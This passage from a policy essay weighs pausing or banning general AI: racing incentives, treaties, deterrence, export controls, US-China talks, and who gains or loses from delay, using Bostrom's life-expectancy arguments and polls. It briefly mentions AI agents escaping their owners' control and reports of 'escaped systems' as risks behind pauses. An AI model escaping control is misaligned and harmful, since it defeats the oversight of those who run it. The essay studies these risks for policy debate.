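All of these pauses are short enough to fit within a lead of a few months. They also protect the companies that pause, since an escaped agent can damage its owner's business, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would accept a long delay for the world's benefit.

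So far, the financial cost of delay has been modest. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day it announced its delay, although a broker also recommended them and a major stock index added the company that day. Investors may be less tolerant of a delay lasting years.

Rivals mostly responded with support, as they had in September. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, while models kept getting more powerful. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

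Competition law is another obstacle. According to Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, American specialists fear that a joint slowdown could count as an illegal agreement between competitors, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. A company may therefore be free to stop only on its own, which achieves the least.

### Whether racing is in the racer's own interest

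People who favour racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects this description, arguing that racing increases several risks, that its advocates may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, even a purely self-interested state may have reason not to race.

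An invented example shows where the argument starts to work. A state values winning safely at +100, a rival's safe victory at −50, a catastrophe at −1,000 and an outcome in which both sides stop at 0. If the rival stops, racing alone is worth

100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

where p is the risk of catastrophe. This is positive only if p is below about 9 percent. Above that, the state would rather both sides stopped than win by itself.

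If the rival races, holding back is harder to defend. If the rival would run a 10 percent risk without competition, staying out is worth −145. Joining the race gives the state an even chance of winning but makes both sides hurry. If that raises the risk above about 17 percent, joining is worth less than staying out, and the state should stay out even though the rival continues.

The conclusion depends on how bad it would be to lose. A government that considered a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe would join the race at almost any risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the numbers in their matrices only rank the outcomes, and the same is true of the numbers here.

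The argument for racing assumes that the winner will control the superintelligence. If nobody can control it, the winner gains nothing that the loser doesn't, and the argument fails. But this will dissuade only decision-makers who believe it. In the example, a government that puts the risk at 1 percent should race. President Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for superintelligence, is his administration's term for AI).

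Racing may also prevent anyone from finding out who is right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

### Ways to bring rivals in

A government that is willing to stop if others do can promise to stop on that condition. If the others refuse, it gives up almost nothing, but it also removes no risk. The promise works best when both sides prefer stopping together to winning alone, as in the example with a risk above 9 percent. Each side must also be able to see whether the other has kept its word.

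Within one country, a law can replace the promise, but an American law doesn't bind Chinese laboratories. Amodei wants Congress to impose audits and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can afford the fixed costs and small firms can't. Amodei says the rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he would let regulators decide where that begins.

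In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It sets numerical thresholds for what countries may do, but describes many of them as best guesses that need more study. It cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, because that treaty left inspection details to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

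A treaty's value depends largely on those inspections. Suppose a treaty reduces the careless rival's chance of building from 90 to 30 percent, but a project run in secret carries a 30 percent risk instead of 20. The total risk is then 9 percent, compared with 18 percent from stopping without a treaty and 10 percent from going ahead. If better inspections cut the rival's chance of building to 10 percent, the total risk falls to 3 percent.

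Countries outside the treaty could also develop general AI. A 2020 study found 72 projects trying to do so in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most have no hope of succeeding soon. But if ten projects each had an independent 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40 percent. One draft treaty, quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), would oblige its members to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent development in countries that haven't joined. Those measures could include trade sanctions, and a government might also read the phrase as permission for an attack.

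Deterrence relies mainly on such threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. This requires neither trust nor a signed agreement. If the threat cut the rival's chance of building from 90 to 40 percent, a country that stopped would face a total risk of 8 percent instead of 18, plus whatever risk of war the threat created.

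That added risk could be considerable, because the states most worth deterring have nuclear weapons. A government can find a data centre more easily than it can learn what a laboratory plans to research, so it might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Deterrence also becomes less useful as training needs fewer chips, because there is less to find.

Export controls slow a rival directly. On 16 November the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. These controls can lengthen America's lead, but they make the world safer only if American companies spend the extra time on safety.

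Export controls also have drawbacks. China has threatened countermeasures, and Bessent says Chinese firms are trying to build their own chips and so are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy. If China succeeds, the United States loses its influence over Chinese computing power. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, controls may increase both the leader's advantage and the enmity between the two sides, which have opposite effects on the leader's safety.

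### Talks between the United States and China

In September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council calls it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

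Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would check it.

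None of these measures limits what either country may build, so they do little yet to reduce the chance that a rival continues. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which would rule out a treaty like MIRI's.

The channel for reporting incidents could still matter because it might change each government's estimate of the risk. With the values in the earlier example, a government that puts the risk at 5 percent prefers to win alone. If reports of escaped systems on both sides raised its estimate to 10 percent, it would prefer that both countries stop.

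## Who bears the costs and who gains

Even if every country stopped together, a ban on general AI would affect their citizens very differently. The break-even calculations don't show this because they add up everyone's years of life, and the total can be higher under a policy that makes some people lose almost everything.

### An old man and a young woman

In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence now rather than never raises the average person's life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. That limit assumes the average of 40 remaining years. It is higher for people with fewer years to lose, such as a man of 88 who can expect 5 more, and lower for people with more, such as a healthy woman of 20 in a rich country who can expect 60.

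If success with AI would bring 1,400 more years of life, a man with 5 years left could accept up to a 99.6 percent risk of death from AI without lowering his expected lifespan, and a woman with 60 years left could accept up to 95.7 percent. These limits are close because both remaining lifespans are tiny compared with 1,400 years. If success would bring only 70 years, his limit is 93 percent and hers is 14 percent, because he would risk 5 years to gain 65, while she would risk 60 to gain 10. Two people can therefore agree on the risk from AI and still disagree completely about a permanent ban.

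A ten-year ban divides them even when the prize is 1,400 years. Suppose that launching now carries a 10 percent risk and that the ban removes all of it. At a steady death rate, the man has only a 14 percent chance of surviving the ten years. The woman's yearly risk of dying is already about 0.07 percent, the level that Bostrom expects everyone to enjoy after a successful launch, so waiting costs her no years at all. The table shows their expected years of life, with the average person's chance of dying based on the actual number of deaths:

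| Person | Launch now | Launch in ten years | Effect of the ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man of 88 | 1,260 | 194 | −1,066 |
| Average person | 1,260 | 1,300 | +40 |
| Woman of 20 | 1,260 | 1,400 | +140 |

With ten such women and one such man, the ban adds 334 years in total, although the man loses 1,066. With five women and one man, launching now gives the higher total, although five of the six people would do better to wait.

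### What other groups gain and lose

Seriously ill people of any age are in the old man's position, and the poor may be too. Bostrom argues that people whose lives are hard now have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Similarly, in the growth calculation, someone with a quarter of the average American's consumption should accept a much larger risk in return for faster growth. Bostrom adds that people in poor countries have less time to wait, on average, than people in rich ones, because their younger populations narrow the gap in remaining life expectancy but don't close it.

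Workers who would lose their jobs to general AI have a reason to want delay apart from survival. In Jones's model with γ at 2, losing half of an average American income lowers a person's wellbeing by a sixth, so postponing that loss by ten years is worth about 1.7 years of life at today's income. This is tiny next to 1,400 years, but it could decide whether someone who expects only modest medical progress favors delay. In a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll, 70 percent of Americans said AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs.

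A narrow-only policy would protect only some of these workers, because it would still allow systems such as self-driving trucks. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, fears an endless line of those trucks on the interstate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Owners of AI companies would lose profits during a ban, unless their companies sell narrow tools. The model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that households that are already rich receive more of the AI labour when it arrives. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites research by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo in which automation increases wealth inequality because owners of capital receive a larger share of the gains.

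More money gives a rich owner little reason to risk his life. With γ (relative risk aversion) at 2, someone who already consumes 100 times as much as the average American can gain at most 0.14 percent in wellbeing from unlimited wealth, so he shouldn't accept even a 0.2 percent risk of death for it. He might accept a larger risk for a longer life, for fame, or to stop a rival from building general AI first.

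People in countries that build no AI face the same risk of extinction as everyone else, but they have no say over the laboratories and may get a smaller share of the gains. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz warn, in work cited in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, that AI could undo development strategies based on cheap labour and widen the gap between countries. A ban on general AI would give these countries more time to grow in the usual way, though narrow robots could also compete with their factories. The ban would also delay cures. Some narrow tools would help these countries in the meantime. Machine translation, for example, makes it easier to sell across language barriers.

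Children born after a ten-year ban would lose little from the delay, because the treatments would already be in development when they were born. A catastrophe would prevent them from existing, and how much that matters depends on the moral standing of future people.

### Priority for the worst off

Many policymakers give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this approach favours an earlier launch, because the worst off have the most to gain and the old and ill among them can't wait for better odds. In the group of ten women and one man, giving his years about a third more weight than theirs is enough to reverse the result.

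The argument depends on what makes a person badly off. Consider a third person, a woman of 30 with a fatal illness:

| Person | Years lived | Years left | Total lifespan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man of 88 | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Ill woman of 30 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Healthy woman of 20 | 20 | 60 | 80 |

If the worst off are those with the fewest years left, the man and the ill woman have equal claims, and both want an early launch.

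If the worst off are those who have lived the fewest years so far, the healthy woman has priority, and she would rather wait. Bostrom rejects this measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the child has the stronger claim just because he has lived less. The example is convincing, but both patients would otherwise die at the same age, so it is equally consistent with measuring who is worst off by total lifespan.

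By total lifespan, the ill woman has by far the strongest claim, followed by the healthy woman and then the old man. Bostrom gets a different order for most people in rich countries because he assumes that life expectancy will keep rising at its recent pace. Today's children would then benefit from many decades of medical progress, and people around 80 would have the shortest lives. But the healthy woman would need more than 13 extra years from medicine to reach a greater age than this particular man. For poor countries, Bostrom says, infant deaths make the pattern unclear.

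The last measure treats a life as complete at about seventy, so that dying earlier is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would justify a significantly longer wait. The man of 88 would have no extra years worth gaining. If the healthy woman would otherwise live, on average, 47 of the 50 years before her seventieth birthday, a successful launch would raise that to about 49. She therefore shouldn't accept a risk above roughly 4 percent for the extra time, unless the launch also made her life better.

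Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because he suspects that it confuses age with the illness, pain, loneliness and bleak prospects that usually come with it. Superintelligence might remove all of these. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. Those who made decisions for the patients underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

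The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle whether other people should run a risk for them. A man of 88 can want to go on living as much as anyone and still have had more than his fair share of years. Bostrom notes that this fair-shares argument is a separate view, and that the fair share would rise if living to 500 became normal.

Priority for the worst off should also cover the people a failed launch would kill. A child who dies in a catastrophe at five has a much shorter life than most of the people who die during a ban. Bostrom judges who is worst off by how people's lives would go without superintelligence. If priority goes instead to those whose lives turn out shortest, a failed launch counts for much more, and the argument may favour waiting. His argument is strongest for people who are young and fatally ill, because they are badly off on almost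 any measure.

### When treatments reach the poor

The argument that launching early would help the poor assumes that they would receive the benefits early, but past medical advances have often reached them late. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but people kept catching the disease naturally until 1977. In 1996, doctors in rich countries began to control HIV with drug combinations that cost more than $10,000 a year. By 2003, Indian manufacturers had cut the price to a few hundred dollars, but only about one in fifty people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed the drugs were getting them. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received a Covid-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest countries.

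Such delays matter most to people with the least time left. Suppose treatments reach a poor country ten years after the launch. A man there with 5 years left loses about 144 expected years of life from the ten-year ban, instead of the 1,066 he would lose if treatments arrived without delay, because he would probably die before they reached him even without the ban. But he would still face the full 10 percent risk on the day of the launch, even if the treatment never reached people like him.

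Superintelligence might make treatments so cheap that they spread much faster than HIV drugs did. But patents, prices and a shortage of clinics also slowed the spread of those drugs, and a better way of designing medicines doesn't remove these obstacles. A company that cites the poor as a reason to launch superintelligence early could greatly strengthen its case by committing in advance to supply them with treatments at cost.

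### Consent

People who want general AI would be imposing a risk of death on people who refuse it.

Societies let people endanger each other a little. Every driver, for example, creates some risk for pedestrians who never agreed to it. We accept this because the risk from each journey is tiny and nearly everyone benefits from roads. The same defence doesn't work for a one in ten chance of killing everyone, because that risk is too large and some of the people exposed to it might receive nothing in return.

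A ban on general AI also affects people without their consent, because it can deny treatment to the dying. Its supporters might say that withholding help isn't as bad as causing a death. That defence is reasonable for a company that decides not to build general AI, but weaker for a government that stops others from building it, because the government prevents help as well as withholding it.

A better defence of the ban is that nobody has a right to a treatment that seriously endangers other people. This defence gets weaker as the danger shrinks. If the risk were one in a million, it would be hard to justify the ban to the 30-year-old woman who would die without the treatment.

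Requiring everyone's consent would block the launch of superintelligence, as Haggstrom concedes, but it would also block the ban. The solid majority he proposes is more practical, though in a vote, a mild preference counts as much as a matter of life and death. Only about 8 percent of people will die in the next ten years, so the rest could easily outvote those who lose most by waiting. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes an initiative that, like the open letter of October 2025, would make public support a condition for lifting a ban on superintelligence. To apply that condition, someone would have to decide whether "public" meant one country's voters or the whole world.

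### What polls find

Most polls on the subject ask about superintelligence, but Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) also asked about something close to general AI. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It described "expert-level" AI as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI as systems that would significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

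The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports survey results on both kinds of AI. For expert-level AI, 17 percent said nobody should ever develop it, and another 40 percent wanted development to stop until someone proves it is safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 64 percent chose one of these two answers, including 30 percent who chose "never". Only 5 percent wanted companies to develop either kind as quickly as possible. A conditional ban on general AI thus has far more support than a permanent one.

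Of the respondents, 83 percent called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. For superhuman AI, 58 percent called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason, while 22 percent called it a bad one. Some people apparently don't want the longer lives that calculations in years of life count as a benefit.

Support for a ban can depend heavily on the alternatives offered. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a September 2026 Bryson Gillette poll of 1,000 registered voters, in which 58 percent opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters from opt-in internet panels chose between two policies at a time. They preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation, by 63 to 17 percent,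 but preferred mandatory safety standards to that ban, by 66 to 21 percent. Many people who support a ban may therefore accept a weaker rule if they think it will protect them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

None of these polls shows that old people are impatient for general AI, as Bostrom's reasoning might suggest. The AI Policy Institute found that 73 percent of voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. Two other polls found the opposite pattern. In a survey of 2,140 adults, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, according to the Los Angeles Times. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of those surveyed said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. In the other poll,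 65 percent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 or over, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Poorer Americans don't seem impatient either. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, an immediate pause until AI is proven safe was the second most popular approach among people with household incomes below $50,000. It didn't reach the top three in richer groups.

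Bostrom expects some of this mismatch between people's interests and their opinions. People disagree about how dangerous AI is, and old people may put their grandchildren first. Pollsters also didn't ask anyone to choose between a stated risk of extinction and a stated number of years.

These polls are also weak evidence about how people would vote. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their two most important issues. All of these polls covered only Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the people a failed launch could kill.

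### Compensation

The people who gain from a ban could compensate those who lose by it, but money paid after the ban would come too late for anyone who had died by then. The most obvious way to compensate people while they are alive is public funding for narrow medical AI, particularly tools that treat the diseases most likely to kill people within the next ten years.

On Bostrom's assumptions, such funding could reduce the old man's loss but probably not remove it. If narrow medicine halved his death rate from the first day of the ban, his chance of surviving until the launch would rise from 14 to 37 percent, and his loss would fall from 1,066 to about 739 expected years. Waiting would be as good for him as launching now only if narrow medicine cut his death rate by about 94 percent.

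A large programme would still be affordable. By Jones's method, removing one percentage point of risk is worth $100,000 to each American. If the government collected 1 percent of that from each person once, it would raise about $340 billion.

Medical uses of AI are also among the more popular. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 57 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, while only 17 percent expected one on the country as a whole. But most people don't want AI to replace doctors. When Quinnipiac University asked about reading medical scans, 81 percent preferred a combination of AI and a human, and only 3 percent wanted to rely on AI alone. Narrow tools that doctors supervise would suit that preference.

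Governments could also give dying patients earlier access to experimental drugs, since the patients bear most of the risk, and could pay for cryonics for anyone who wanted it. These measures would give at least some people a chance of living until the launch, and would cost little compared with the benefits the patients would be giving up.

If society launched general AI instead, the winners would owe compensation to displaced workers and to countries that had lost their export industries, though nobody could compensate the victims of a failed launch. The compensation could be shares in AI companies or guaranteed access to treatment. Governments would have to make it binding before the launch, while they still had the power to enforce it.
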